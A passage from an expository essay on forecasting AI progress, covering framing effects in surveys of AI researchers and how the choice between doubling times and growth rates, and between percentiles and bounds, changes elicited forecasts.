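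Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Among the same 227 students, 83 percent of those who saw percentages and 91 percent of those who saw doubling times expected most other participants to underestimate the number of cases.

### Dates and probabilities in AI surveys

Surveys of AI researchers provide evidence about people who know the subject, but they ask for dates instead of growth rates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents. Some gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by a given year, while others gave the year by which the probability of its arrival would reach a given level. Both answers describe points on the same curve of arrival probability over time, and they are not reciprocals of each other.

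*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared these two ways of asking in a 2024 survey about when AI systems will have subjective experience. Among AI researchers given fixed dates, the median probability was 1 percent for 2024 and 25 percent for 2034. Among those given fixed probabilities, the median year for a 10 percent chance was 2030, which fits between those two points. The paper fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two versions (p = 0.88) for researchers and members of the public combined.

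That is mildly reassuring about dates, although failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Also, people given fixed probabilities could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier.

The description of the milestone can matter far more. In the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but the 50 percent date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an effect of framing. The date for outperforming people at every task moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

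Experts can thus give very different answers to closely related questions, which is a reason to test whether they convert correctly between doubling times and growth rates instead of assuming that they do. But we can't infer from the size of the gap how inconsistent their answers in those two units would be.

### Percentiles and bounds

A modeller can reduce the problem by asking for percentiles instead of a lowest and a highest value. Suppose an expert's 10th percentile for a doubling time is 4 months and her median is 6 months. Percentiles convert exactly from doubling times to growth rates, but in reverse order, so her 90th percentile for the growth rate must be 3 doublings per year and her median must be 2.

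Bounds convert just as easily, but they do not show how the probability is distributed between them. It is also often unclear whether "4 to 12 months" covers every possibility or only the likely ones. As the earlier calculations showed, moving a bound can change a forecast as much as changing the shape of the prior.

The modeller must still choose how to spread the probability between percentiles. In the example, 10 percent of the probability lies below 4 months and 40 percent lies between 4 and 6 months. If she spreads the 40 percent evenly over months, half of it falls below 5 months, so the chance of a doubling time under 5 months is 10 + 20 = 30 percent. If she spreads it evenly over growth rates, from 2 to 3 doublings per year, three fifths of it falls above 2.4 doublings per year, the rate that corresponds to 5 months, so the chance is 10 + 24 = 34 percent. Spreading it evenly on a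 logarithmic scale gives 32 percent.

If 4 and 6 months had been hard bounds, the two flat distributions would have given 50 and 60 percent. Treating them as percentiles reduces the difference from ten percentage points to four, because only 40 percent of the probability lies between them.

In general, suppose a gap contains a probability p and its longest doubling time is k times its shortest. The greatest disagreement between the two ways of filling it is

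p × (√k − 1) / (√k + 1).

For hard bounds of 3 and 12 months, p is 1 and k is 4, so the disagreement can reach 33 percentage points. For the gap between 4 and 6 months, the maximum is about four points. If the expert also gives a 25th percentile of 4.8 months, that maximum falls to about 1.4 points, so a few more percentiles can make the choice of unit almost irrelevant in the middle of the distribution.

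This assumes that the percentiles express what the expert believes. The conversion is exact, but an expert who gives 4 months as her 10th percentile for the doubling time might not give 3 doublings per year as her 90th percentile for the growth rate. A modeller can ask for both and show her any mismatch.

The average of several experts' medians depends on the unit, as does the average of Tadepalli's four estimates. With an odd number of experts, taking the median of their answers avoids this problem, because the same expert is in the middle in either unit.

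Percentiles provide little information about the shape of a distribution beyond the outermost ones. The expert in the example puts 10 percent of her probability below 4 months but does not give a minimum. The table shows two ways of spreading that 10 percent, for two different minimums.

| Shortest doubling time | Even over | Chance of a doubling time under 2 months | Tail's contribution to the mean growth rate, doublings per year |
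|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Months | 3.3% | 0.6 |
| 1 month | Growth rates | 6.7% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 months | Months | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 months | Growth rates | 9.7% | 6.2 |

Lifland's 10th percentile keeps the chance of a doubling time under 2 months below 10 percent, no matter how the modeller fills in the tail below it, but it doesn't limit the mean growth rate. Johnson and Lifland disagreed about doubling times of a few days, which fall in this tail.

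The slow tail has the same problem, since the 10 percent of probability above the 90th percentile could include cases in which growth almost stops. Experts also disagree most about this end. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey, with answers collected from 2012 onward, that asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and the means were 2036, 2081 and 2183. The standard deviation between respondents was almost 400 years for the 90 percent year, compared with about 60 for the 10 percent year. Also asking for a 99th percentile would leave less probability above the highest percentile, but few experts could have good grounds for their answer.
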